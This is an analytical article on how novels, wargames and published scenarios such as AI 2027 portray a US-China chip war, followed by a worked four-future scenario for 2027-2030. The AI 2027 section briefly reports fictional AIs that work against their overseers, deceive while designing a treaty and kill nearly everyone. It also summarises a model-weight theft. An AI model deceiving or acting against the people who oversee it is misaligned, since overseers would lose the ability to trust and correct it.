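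- It is set no more than a generation or two ahead.
- The writers do research as they would for nonfiction, including interviews with experts.
- Endnotes give the sources.

The writers also need characters and a plot good enough to keep people reading. Someone once proposed a similar novel about American health care to Cole and Singer, but had no story or characters, and the project made no progress. The opposite mistake is to use storytellers who haven't done the research. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA asked Hollywood writers for ideas about terrorism and got film plots that had little to do with how terrorists worked.

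These rules make a story's details more trustworthy, but they help less with its plot. An endnote showing that a weapon exists can't establish that a government would use it when the story needs it to.

### *Ghost Fleet* and its sabotaged chips

In Cole and Singer's 2015 novel *Ghost Fleet*, a council of Chinese officers and tycoons called the Directorate has replaced the Communist Party. The Directorate disables American satellites, attacks Pearl Harbor and occupies Hawaii. New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military* notes that infected microchips help the attackers get into American weapons systems.

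Most of the chip contest is about access to chips, but *Ghost Fleet* is about the danger of using chips that have been sabotaged. The chips in a modern weapon have passed through several companies and countries, and buyers can't easily search billions of transistors for a hidden circuit that does nothing until it receives a signal. Beijing similarly worries about back doors in Nvidia's chips.

American officials paid attention to the novel. Cole and Singer say they have briefed more than 75 organisations on it, including the White House and the CIA, and that the head of the US Navy passed an early copy to other admirals. They also tell of an admiral who yawned in a meeting because the book had kept him up at night. One of its scenarios affected his programme, and an endnote showed that they hadn't invented it. By their account, another admiral promised to look into it, which eventually led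 to an investigation aimed at fixing the weakness.

According to New Lines Magazine, the authors also say that *Ghost Fleet* prompted investigations into supply-chain security, and point out that the Navy gave its name to a $3.6 billion programme for unmanned ships. The shared name doesn't show that the novel led to the programme. There is better evidence that officers read the novel, since even a critical reviewer from the Air Force says many commanders asked their subordinates to read it.

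The method has spread since then. Singer and Cole (2025) say in *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later* that they have used it with more than 60 partners, including every American military service. In February 2026, the defence news site Defense One (2026) launched a monthly series of their stories, "Fictional Intelligence". Singer and Cole's company, Useful Fiction, sells commissioned stories and workshops, so they have a commercial interest in persuading people that fiction works. Writers about AI also mix research and storytelling, as in the scenario *AI 2027*.

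### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Each detail added to a story makes it easier to believe but less likely to come true. *Burdensome Details*, an essay about this error, describes a 1982 experiment in which psychologists asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. Those estimates can't both be right, because the break happens in every case where both events happen.

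The same thing can happen with a story about a chip war:

1. The US-China truce lapses in January 2027.
2. Washington brings back the affiliates rule.
3. Beijing stops exporting rare earths to the United States.
4. American car factories close.
5. Washington relaxes its limits on AI chips to get them open again.

Suppose each step has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The whole five-step story then has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵), so it will probably not come true even though each step is more likely than not. A sixth step at 70% would lower the chance to 12%. Even at 90% a step, the five-step story would have only a 59% chance. The 70% is invented, and it is generous for the last step, since Washington kept its main chip limits throughout the mineral crisis of 2025.

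The 17% is the probability of only this route to looser chip limits. Washington might relax the limits for some other reason, such as a trade deal, so the overall probability that it relaxes them is higher. Planners who care about an outcome should therefore look for several routes to it.

The 1982 experiment also shows why stories are useful. The two groups answered different questions, so no forecaster contradicted himself. Those whose question didn't mention an invasion of Poland may not have thought of one as a cause. A good scenario can bring up a cause that planners have missed, but they need another way to judge how likely it is.

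### What tests of these methods have found

Forecasting is the easiest of the four methods to test. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The paper uses the Brier score, which takes the squared difference between the forecast and the result for each possible outcome and adds them up. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.5.

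In the first year the researchers randomly assigned people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Scenario training taught them to think of more possible futures and to use decision trees. Probability training taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before. Scenario training improved accuracy and probability training improved it more, but the differences were small. Among people working alone, the average score in the middle weeks of a question was 0.40 with either scenario training or no training, and 0.36 with probability training (lower is better).

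This is only indirect evidence about scenario planning. The training took about 45 minutes, and the questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. Shell was making investments that would last decades and wanted its managers to be ready for several futures, a readiness that a Brier score doesn't measure.

Most of the evidence from Shell comes from people who worked on its scenarios or admired them. Shell is also only one company, and companies that had less success with the method have had little reason to write about it. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, say that even at Shell, scenarios became established only after training, better coordination and a redesign of the company's planning system. An article in strategy+business reports complaints that scenario planning has shrunk into workshops lasting three or four days, after which everyone goes back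 to business as usual.

Wargames and novels are harder to test because they don't usually produce probabilities. Researchers could compare the decisions of people who played a game with those of people who only read a briefing, but they would need many players and an agreed way to judge the decisions. Without such tests, the case for games and fiction rests mostly on what participants and authors say about them.

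### What critics say about war novels

Colonel Mark Jacobsen of the US Air Force's Air University reviewed *Ghost Fleet* and two later novels about a US-China war. He argues in *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction* that novelists who want to influence policy should face the same scrutiny as other writers. A novelist who gets something badly wrong can say it was only fiction, but by then officers may have absorbed the book's assumptions.

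| Novel | How the war starts | What ends or decides it | Jacobsen's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ghost Fleet* (2015) | The Directorate attacks by surprise and occupies Hawaii | A powerful naval gun | Nuclear risk and economic ties are almost absent |
| *2034* (2021) | Cyberattacks on American ships and a fighter jet | Another country intervenes | China's complicated plan works too smoothly |
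| *White Sun War* (2023) | China invades Taiwan in 2028 | American technology held in reserve | Beijing might never accept defeat |

All three novels depend on what he calls "cyber magic", in which hacking works whenever the plot requires it. He also finds them centred on the United States. Because Cole and Singer invented the Directorate, they didn't have to work out what the Communist Party wants and what limits it. Those limits matter in the real contest and probably help explain why Beijing did not restore its mineral ban in November 2026.

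A war novel also has to contain a war, so its readers don't see the crises that end quietly. The extension of a suspended mineral ban would be dull in a novel, but it was one of the most important Chinese decisions of that month. Someone who learned about the contest mainly from such novels could easily conclude that war was inevitable.

### The practitioners' reply

Singer describes the stories in the Defense One series as tools for thinking and says they "are not predictions." He and Cole recommend using fiction together with other methods. They say a Chinese officer misread *Ghost Fleet* as a justification for an American military build-up, although the war in it goes badly for the United States. An American professor took them for technology enthusiasts, and they reply that the book warns against too much faith in technology. Jacobsen draws a similar lesson from the novels' weaknesses.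 None of the novelists found a convincing way to end the war, perhaps because a real one would have no good ending either.

This is a fair defence of what Cole and Singer intended, but they also keep track of what they call "*Ghost Fleet* moments" that have come true. One is that the Navy retired its railgun, the kind of gun that wins the novel's decisive battle, "too early". Only a war would show whether it was too early. They also suggest that a story may be most useful for what it prevents. That may be true, but it makes a warning almost impossible to refute, because they could credit the warning if nobody sabotages American chips and claim a correct prediction if somebody does.

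Planners can avoid this problem by turning a scenario's early signs into forecasts. They could ask the writer of a chip-war story how likely the affiliates rule is to be back in force on 11 January 2027. A writer who says 30% would score 0.18 if the rule stays suspended and 0.98 if it returns, where lower is better. It would take a few dozen such scores to show how well the writer understands the contest.

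## What published scenarios say about a chip war

Most chip-war stories are too vague to check, but a few include dates and numbers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between an American and a Chinese AI company. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a reply from the same month, has China invade Taiwan in late 2026. In *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish* (2025), Frazier imagines a worldwide chip shortage that begins in 2028. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) estimates how much of the world's compute Europe will have.

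All four scenarios are Western, and the Chinese leaders in them act as Western writers expect them to. Taiwanese people play an active part in only one. Chinese readers may have seen a different version of *AI 2027*, since a Chinese summary that appeared within a day of its release left out the parts about China.

### A race decided by compute

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with three other forecasters and the blogger Scott Alexander. It gives their best guess of how superhuman AI might arrive, and they mainly worry that people will lose control of it. Chips matter in the story because they determine which country is ahead when superhuman AI arrives.

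By mid-2026 in the story, China has 12% of the world's AI compute, or 3 million H100-equivalents, twice as much as a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million China added that year, Huawei supplied 800,000, smugglers supplied 450,000, and the rest came from legal imports of weaker chips. These figures come from *Compute Forecast*, a supplement by Dean (2025). Dean expects chips to improve by 1.35 times a year and chip production to grow by 1.65 times, so the world's compute grows about tenfold between March 2025 and the end of 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents. China keeps roughly the same share in the forecast because Washington enforces its controls poorly. Dean also counts half of the compute outside the United States and China as China's, because much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore.

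China's leader decides this isn't enough and nationalises AI research. By the end of 2026 the best researchers are joining a group led by DeepCent, a fictional company, and most new chips go to a secure zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Some Communist Party members suggest blockading or invading Taiwan.

"AI 2027" has China turn to theft first. In February 2027 its agents steal the weights of the newest model from OpenBrain, the fictional American leader. Because the file is 2.5 terabytes, they copy it in 25 pieces, each from a different server. Each server sends less than a gigabyte a second, so together they use no more than about a quarter of the data centre's outgoing capacity. All the pieces are out within five minutes.

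The stolen model helps China less than it hoped. By August DeepCent still works at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips to run copies of the model and test their ideas. American companies have 70% of the world's compute and China has 10%. Hawks in Beijing again urge action against Taiwan, while the White House tightens chip controls and asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres.

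In the story, America has seven times China's compute but leads by only a few months. *Why America Wins*, a follow-up from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, attributes the short lead to American compute being split among many companies. The leading company has only 15–20% of the world's total, so if China puts 10% of the world's total into one project, the American leader has at most twice as much compute.

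A critic objected in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* that Dean's section on chip production almost completely ignores China. But Dean counts Huawei's chips when he divides up the world's compute, and the AI Futures Project points out that Huawei's cluster needs about twice the wafer and memory area to match Nvidia's performance. Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, which supports Dean.

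### Chips that enforce a treaty

*AI 2027* splits into two endings in autumn 2027, when OpenBrain's oversight committee learns that the company's newest AI may be working against it. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and the president gives OpenBrain most of its American rivals' chips to protect its lead. OpenBrain then has five times DeepCent's compute. This gap is America's main advantage but also the most likely cause of a war, because China is so afraid of falling permanently behind that it considers going to war. Washington responds by tightening export controls again and requiring location tracking on all chips.

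No war comes in either ending. The two countries sign a treaty and enforce it through their chips:

1. The most advanced American and Chinese AIs design a new AI whose first priority is to uphold the treaty.
2. They also design chips that can run only this AI and that reveal tampering.
3. Chip factories switch to making them.
4. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so neither gains by backing out halfway.
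5. International monitors check the work. They don't have to find every old chip, because once the new AI runs on most chips in both countries, a government that broke the treaty would first have to defeat its own machines.

In the story, replacing all the world's AI chips takes several months. Dean expects factories to make chips equivalent to 60 million H100s in 2027, when the world's stock reaches the equivalent of 100 million, so replacing them all at that rate would take 20 months. The treaty also works only if the AIs that design it are honest. In the racing ending they aren't, and the treaty AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

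Kokotajlo and his co-authors call the story a forecast, not a recommendation, but they have since made policy recommendations. In *Why America Wins*, they urge Washington to make chip controls its top priority. They think this could decide whether the American lead shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 or lasts beyond 2035. They also cite a proposal to improve enforcement for only $57 million.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a sequel to *AI 2027* that, unlike the original, it calls a recommendation. In it the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan rests on a "verified slowdown" by both countries. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of AI compute is in data centres large enough for governments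 to declare, and monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one. Each country might also build new data centres on neutral ground, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's data centres there without starting a world war.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the two governments would still have to trust each other's first declaration of what they own, and that many of the monitoring systems don't exist yet. The declaration would be awkward for Beijing, which would have to list smuggled chips for American inspectors. By Epoch AI's median estimate, these chips made up about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

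### An invasion that slows AI down

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* accepts most of *AI 2027*'s technical assumptions but changes the politics. The title is partly a joke, since the story includes a depression and the conquest of Taiwan. The story is optimistic only in that superhuman AI doesn't arrive this decade.

In one scenario, a trade war in 2025 puts most AI companies out of business or in severe financial trouble. By early 2026, it has cut the United States off from most of Taiwan's chips. This removes one reason for Americans to defend the island, so when China invades late that year, the United States does not intervene. TSMC's engineers destroy their own plant before Chinese troops can take it. The United States and China then rush to build replacements, which will take more than four years.

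China then pools its remaining chips and trains a model slightly better than its best human researcher. Thousands of copies of it think so much alike that they help about as much as ten very fast colleagues. Chinese research speeds up only threefold, and by the end of 2027 AI progress is slowing everywhere. The writer hopes campaigners can use the delay to win a treaty limiting new chip factories, and says only two leaders would need to agree to it.

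The story illustrates how the silicon shield could fail. If Americans stopped depending on Taiwan's chips, Taiwan would lose its protection while China still had reasons to attack. As in the story, losing TSMC would also stop production of most new AI chips, because Arizona plants still can't package them.

A member of the *AI 2027* team called this scenario the best alternative anyone had offered so far but said that it ended too soon, with no account of 2028 and 2029. The criticism is fair, because the invasion only delays the dangers described in *AI 2027*, and the story ends before the delay is over. Existing chips would keep running, researchers would keep finding ways to use them better, and the new foundries would open in the early 2030s.

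### A shortage told as an encyclopedia entry

Kevin Frazier wrote his scenario as a fictional Wikipedia entry last edited in March 2034. China blockades Taiwan from late 2028 through 2029, and Russia stops ASML's production of lithography machines with a cyberattack. Congress responds with $750 billion for chipmaking, about 19 times the manufacturing grants in the CHIPS Act of 2022. But each project needs unanimous approval from representatives of five agencies, and by 2031 they have allocated only $50 billion.

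In one scenario, large AI companies keep working with the chips they already have, while start-ups and universities stop work. The projects that stop include a university effort to predict severe storms, whose forecasts could have guided evacuations in the 2030 hurricane season.

Frazier uses the story to argue for "abundance", an approach from a book by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. They want governments to start from a goal, such as building more houses, and remove procedures that get in the way. Frazier would speed up approvals for chip factories and power plants, and give researchers access to public compute.

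The plot only partly supports that argument. A fab takes two or three years to build, so even one approved immediately in 2029 would have opened around the end of the shortage, and it would have needed machines from ASML, which Russia had disabled. Faster permits would help more if they came before the crisis, as they do in the happier alternative Frazier sketches at the end. Permits also weren't the main problem for TSMC, Intel and Samsung's recent American plants, which lacked skilled workers or customers.

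Unlike the other stories, Frazier's has a third country attack a chokepoint. American planners usually see ASML as a way to put pressure on China, but a successful attack on it would hurt the United States and its allies most, since they are the ones buying its EUV machines.

### Europe as a third party

In the other three stories, Europe is slow or irrelevant. British officials don't know what OpenBrain has built, the EU promises a competitive AI "any year now", and European monitoring rules delay the attempt to replace ASML's lost production. Europe 2031 describes how Europe could avoid this, and argues that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a continent with plenty of its own compute. Its latest version is from June 2026, the month in which the US government used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two best models.

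The forecast measures compute by the electricity that AI data centres can draw. This rises from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 in 2031, with growth slowing because ASML can't build EUV machines fast enough. There are two branches:

| Share of world AI compute in 2031 | Default branch | Ambitious European policy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Just under 70% | About 60% |
| China | About 15% | About 13.5% |
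| Europe | Just over 5% | 15% |
| Rest of the world | About 11% | Slightly less |

Europe gains mostly at America's expense because it attracts American companies and uses its position in the chip supply chain to get more American-designed chips. China loses little because it is already moving away from Western technology.

The forecasters acknowledge that measuring in gigawatts makes China look stronger than it is. Its chips use more power for the same work, so its current share is 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents. If that difference in efficiency lasted, China's 15% share in gigawatts in 2031 would be only about 7% in H100-equivalents.

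The forecasters count data centres located in Europe, but for China they count chips that Chinese companies own. The European figures would therefore include a French site full of Microsoft's chips, which would create jobs in France, even though Washington could still give orders to Microsoft. The ambitious branch also needs about 56 gigawatts in Europe by 2031, compared with 21 in the default branch and 2 at the end of 2026. Most of the extra 35 gigawatts would have to open in 2030 and 2031, which looks very hard.

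The AI Futures Project gives Europe almost no role. An earlier draft of its *Compute Forecast* puts 87% of the world's compute in the United States in 2026, 11% in China, and 2% everywhere else.

### How the scenarios differ

| Scenario | Purpose | Compute | Turning point | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | A best guess about superhuman AI | China has 10–12% and concentrates it | Theft of a model, then a vote on slowing down | None in the story; later, strict chip controls and a verified slowdown |
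| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | A less pessimistic alternative | Stops growing after TSMC's destruction | Invasion of Taiwan in late 2026 | A treaty limiting new chip factories |
| Frazier | An argument for faster approvals | Scarce from 2028 to 2031 | Blockade of Taiwan and sabotage of ASML | Faster permits and public compute |
| Europe 2031 | A case for European investment | Grows more than tenfold by 2031 | Whether Europe changes policy in 2026 | Triple Europe's share |

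The scenarios differ most on Taiwan. In *AI 2027*, its factories keep supplying American companies throughout the race, even though both sides move forces around the island. In the “Optimistic” story and Frazier's, that supply stops. This difference largely explains why the scenarios describe different futures for AI.

### What had happened by December 2026

| Claim | Date in the scenario | Events by early December 2026 | Result |
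|---|---|---|---|
| The world has 40 million H100-equivalents | End of 2026 | 20 million sold by the end of 2025; Nvidia alone due to add 23 million | Close, but a little low |
| China has 12% of the world's compute | Mid-2026 | About a tenth, including rented chips | Close |
| China's best models are six months behind | Mid-2026 | Two to four months on most measures | Close, but a little long |
| China merges its AI companies' research | Mid-2026 onwards | They still compete | Missed |
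| The United States loses most of its Taiwanese chips | Early 2026 | TSMC kept supplying them | Wrong |
| China invades Taiwan | Late 2026 | Trump and Xi extended their truce | Had not happened |
| China steals an American model's weights | February 2027 | | Untested |
| Washington requires location tracking on chips | December 2027 | Nvidia has optional software; a bill is in Congress | Untested |
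| China blockades Taiwan | Late 2028 | | Untested |

Dean's compute forecast did best, partly because some of its errors cancelled out. Dean estimated that the world had 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and expected the stock to roughly double in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found that it tripled, which implies a starting point nearer 7 million. Errors also offset each other in *AI 2027*, which has Huawei make 2 million 910C chips in a year, each worth 0.4 of an H100. Huawei made fewer chips, but each was worth about three-quarters of an H100.

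Epoch AI's figure of 5% for China at the end of 2025 is well below Dean's 12%, but it leaves out smuggled and rented chips, many of which Dean counts. The Institute for Progress, which counts in a similar way to Dean, estimated that China had 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026, when the world had roughly 40 to 50 million. Excluding the million or so that China rented abroad, it had 3.6 million, compared with 3 million in the story at a date a few months earlier.

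In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI had progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own scenario, though compute had grown mostly as expected. At that pace, and allowing for slower growth in training compute, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected slower progress, reported that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved towards that view in 2025 and back in early 2026.

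The AI Futures Project accepts that China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came in the 2030s, when it may make many more of its own chips. The case that *Why America Wins* makes for American victory therefore gets weaker with each year that this period is delayed.

### What the writers missed

In these stories, China wants every chip it can get and Washington decides how many that will be. None of the writers expected Beijing to turn good chips away, but after Washington approved the H200 in January 2026, Beijing held it back to protect Huawei's market. A government that expects a decisive AI race within two years would be unlikely to do that, so China's leaders either don't expect one or think dependence on Nvidia is the greater danger.

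The first explanation has some support. In April 2026, Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve many industries and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Beijing wants more control over scattered data centres, though. OODA Loop's *"Stargate of China" plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower* describes a cluster of data centres under construction in Wuhu, but they won't match the American Stargate project they are named after. Forkast reports that DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai in 2027. State-backed investors are involved in Chinese AI companies, but a company about to merge into a secret national project would have little reason to seek public shareholders.

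American policy was also less steady than in *AI 2027*, where controls stay weak until Washington tightens them in August 2027. *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI* (Sehgal and Harrison, 2025) notes that Trump signalled within days of the October 2025 truce that he would allow limited Nvidia sales to China, then changed course. By the end of 2026 Washington had approved sales of a much better chip and then restricted the rental of chips abroad. Dean had noticed the compute in Malaysia and Singapore but didn't foresee a rule against renting it to Chinese companies.

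Chip companies have little influence over policy in any of the published scenarios. The White House usually gives an order and its agencies carry it out. None of the scenarios includes anything like the events of November 2026, when the Treasury and the Commerce Department fell out over Nvidia's customers and the company's chief executive briefly lost his job.

The scenarios also leave out Chinese minerals. The characters in *AI 2027*, for example, choose between theft, treaties and war. Beijing began requiring export licences for rare earths in April 2025, the month three of the four scenarios appeared, and the licences helped it win concessions from Washington.

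### What is still untested

Europe 2031 is too recent to judge, but the November rule has already affected one of its assumptions. Exporters now need licences to send AI chips to Malaysia or Brazil, which the forecast counts as part of the rest of the world, whose share it expects to grow. That could send some projects to Europe, although American companies can still build in those countries without a licence. ASML's warning that demand will exceed its supply in 2027 and 2028 is consistent with the slowdown in the forecast.

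The next event due is the theft of model weights that *AI 2027* sets in February 2027. Distillation needs no spies inside a data centre and may make such a theft less worthwhile, though stealing the weights would give the thief the model itself. If nobody reports a theft that month, that won't prove the forecast wrong, because both the victim and the thief would have reasons to keep it secret.

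## A worked scenario of a chip war from 2027 to 2030

Most of the published scenarios follow a single story, so they can't show whether a policy would still make sense if events went another way. Shell's method of comparing several futures can show this, even on a small scale. The example below, which is an illustration, not a forecast, uses that method to test whether Washington should tighten its chip controls, keep them as they stood in early December 2026, or trade some of them away.

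Holding means keeping the November rule on rented chips and leaving H200 licences available. Tightening means keeping the rule and withdrawing the licences. Trading away means letting Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies again, in return for minerals, farm purchases or something else Washington wants. In all three cases, Washington keeps trying to stop smuggling, which Rhodium Group considers a prerequisite for any coherent policy.

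The two uncertainties are how well the November rule works and whether Taiwan's fabs keep running. Washington wrote the rule, but its effect also depends on foreign data-centre operators, their banks and a handful of American inspectors. In two of the four futures, the fabs stop on 1 January 2028 and restart two years later, dates chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### How much compute enforcement could remove

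The Institute for Progress forecast, as ServerNews reports it, gives China 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Call that 100. China rents about a third of it abroad, or 33. Smuggled chips make up another 7, which is an assumption. It amounts to about 620,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025. If enforcement stops a fraction e of both, China is left with

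100 − 40e

Weak enforcement that stops half leaves China with 80. Strict enforcement that stops nine-tenths leaves it with 64. If Chinese factories then replace a fraction r of the loss, China has 100 − 40e(1 − r):

| | Nothing replaced | A quarter replaced | Half replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement (e = 0.5) | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Strict enforcement (e = 0.9) | 64 | 73 | 82 |

Replacing even a quarter would be hard in 2027. Under strict enforcement, it would take about 790,000 H100-equivalents on top of the growth already in the forecast, which is nearly as much as Huawei's whole output in 2026. Huawei doesn't have enough memory to make that many. Beijing could act more quickly by admitting the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, which are worth about 7 points if the forecast doesn't already include them. The rest of the example assumes China replaces nothing.

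The formula probably overstates what enforcement can do. Smuggled chips already in China will keep running. China also now rents about 1 million H100-equivalents, which account for 12 of the 33 points, in data centres where BIS has weaker authority. If BIS stopped nine-tenths of new rentals and nothing else, China would still have 81. Nanos and colleagues also believe the United States itself is the largest source of diverted chips. The new licence requirement for Southeast Asia affects those chips only if they travel through the region.

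Some early evidence suggests that the rule is working. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of research by the firm of that name, reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. At the price Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, that would cover about 157,000 B200s, or 360,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the growth in Chinese rentals that the Institute for Progress expected by the end of 2027. But some of the customers may not be Chinese, and delayed contracts can still go ahead.

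The rental figure is very uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives an upper bound that is higher than the forecast's total for all Chinese compute.

### What a stoppage in Taiwan would do to China's share

The Taiwan calculation uses each side's compute at the end of 2027 and the amount it adds in each of the next two years. Rhodium Group expects an American lead of about six to one in 2027 without stricter enforcement. Six times China's 8.8 million is about 53 million, which would be 22 million more than the United States had a year earlier. The example assumes the United States keeps adding 22 million a year.

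| Millions of H100-equivalents | United States | China, weak enforcement | China, strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at the end of 2027 | 53 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Added each year if Taiwan keeps producing | 22 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Added each year if Taiwan stops | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last row is based on the assumptions that nine-tenths of American additions depend on Taiwan, in line with TSMC's share of advanced capacity, and that China keeps only what its own factories make.

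China's share is C/(C + U), where C is China's compute and U is America's. With weak enforcement, it starts at 7.0/(7.0 + 53), or 11.7%. After two years without Taiwan, China has 9.0 million and the United States 57.4 million, so the share is 13.6%.

| Future | China's share, end of 2027 | End of 2029 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement, Taiwan keeps producing | 9.6% | 10.2% | +0.6 |
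| Weak enforcement, Taiwan keeps producing | 11.7% | 12.4% | +0.7 |
| Strict enforcement, Taiwan stops | 9.6% | 11.7% | +2.1 |
| Weak enforcement, Taiwan stops | 11.7% | 13.6% | +1.9 |

The share changes little. During the stoppage China gets almost a third of all new chips, but there are so few of them that chips installed earlier still make up most of the total. The absolute losses are much bigger. The United States ends 2029 with 57 million H100-equivalents instead of 97 million, and China, under weak enforcement, with 9 million instead of 14 million. Real losses would probably be larger, because the example holds yearly additions flat and they are likely to grow.

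To see which input matters most, take the future with weak enforcement and a stoppage, and change one thing at a time:

| What changes | China's share, end of 2029 | Change since 2027 in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.6% | +1.9 |
| Chinese factories make 2 million a year instead of 1 million | 16.1% | +4.4 |
| Chinese factories make 0.5 million a year | 12.3% | +0.6 |
| Foreign operators cut off all Chinese customers | 11.7% | 0.0 |
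| All American additions depend on Taiwan | 14.6% | +2.8 |
| Four-fifths of American additions depend on Taiwan | 12.8% | +1.0 |
| The stoppage lasts one year | 12.9% | +1.1 |
| The United States starts with 79 million | 9.8% | +1.6 |

The result depends most on China's own output. Two million a year looks too high for 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million that year using only Chinese memory, and a war would also cut off foreign parts. Half a million seems more plausible.

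In a blockade, Washington would almost certainly order foreign operators to stop renting chips to Chinese customers, and China's gain would disappear. Under strict enforcement, the same order would lower China's share only from 11.7% to 11.3%, because few rented chips would be left to cut off. So if Taiwan's chip supply stops, how well Washington enforced the rule beforehand hardly affects China's share.

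The last row of the table reflects a disagreement about how much compute the two countries have now. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one, while the Institute for Progress puts it at about 16 to one for training compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, well below the institute's 4.6 million, though ChinaTalk's estimate may be for an earlier date. A larger starting American lead makes China's share much smaller but barely affects how much a stoppage changes that share.

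### Four futures

In the first future, the rule works and Taiwan keeps producing chips. In February 2027 BIS refuses most licence applications from operators with large Chinese customers, and banks stop lending to projects with such customers. Chinese labs train their models at home and serve foreign users from small blocks of rented chips. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks this division of work is possible. Beijing starts taking months to issue rare-earth licences but never announces a mineral cut-off. Huawei sells every chip it can make. By 2030 the size of the American lead depends mostly on how fast Chinese memory factories have grown.

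In the second future, Taiwan is also producing chips, but the rule works badly. New companies with no visible Chinese owner each rent a few hundred H200s, and others claim to be running recommender systems. American inspectors catch some of them, usually after the models have been trained. Washington blames Malaysia, which replies that it was never given the staff to carry out America's inspections. Beijing protests as strongly as it would have if the rule had worked. Chinese labs stay a few months behind, and both sides of the debate in Washington cite this as evidence for their position.

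In the third future, the rule has worked for a year when Chinese coast guard inspections around Taiwan turn into a blockade in January 2028. American companies have plenty of compute but can't replace hardware that wears out, so they start rationing compute between research and paying customers. Washington wants to put pressure on Beijing, but it can't threaten to cut off the compute Chinese companies rent abroad because the rule has already cut off almost all of it. China stops exporting heavy rare earths. The fabs restart in January 2030, and the first AI chips from new wafers arrive that summer.

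The fourth future has the same blockade, but Chinese companies still rent about 1.5 million H100-equivalents abroad. Operators cut them off within days, and China loses a fifth of its compute. The loss does less damage than it might have because the labs copied their most valuable model weights home when the inspections began. If Washington had privately threatened the cutoff during the weeks of inspections, Beijing might have had one more reason to stop short of a blockade. By the end of 2029, China's share is within half a point of what it would have been under strict enforcement.

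### Dates to watch

Most of the early signs in 2027 concern enforcement and the truce. The dates below stood as of early December 2026.

| Date | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2026 | Last day for deliveries already on their way when the rule took effect | A sharp fall in server shipments to Southeast Asia in January would point to strict enforcement |
| 10 January 2027 | The truce ends | If it lapses and the US affiliates rule returns, Washington is tightening |
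| 19 January 2027 | Public comments on the November rule close | If BIS later raises the 12 million TPP limit, enforcement will be weaker |
| 27 January 2027 | China's suspension of its mineral ban ends | If the ban returns while the truce continues, Beijing is probably answering one particular measure |
| 17 February 2027 | Operators with large Chinese customers need licences | Refusals and closures mean strict enforcement; silence means weak |
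| First quarter of 2027 | Huawei's Ascend 960DT | If a leading lab trains its main model on it, China can replace more of what it loses |
| Third quarter of 2027 | Huawei's Ascend 960PR | A delay would suggest that Huawei is short of dies or memory |
| Autumn 2027 | Communist Party congress | After it, Xi has less domestic reason to avoid a trade war |

The party has held its last four congresses in October or November, five years apart, which is the basis for the last date.

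If the truce lapsed, other measures would return along with the affiliates rule. The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026), a Reuters report, lists a 24% Chinese tariff on American goods and special port fees on American-linked ships among the measures China has suspended until 10 January. Beijing also said it would adjust its tariffs if Washington replaced the ones the Supreme Court had struck down. Washington proposed such replacements on 25 November, so they are probably the greatest threat to the truce. The two governments had not yet finalised a $60 billion package of tariff cuts agreed in September.

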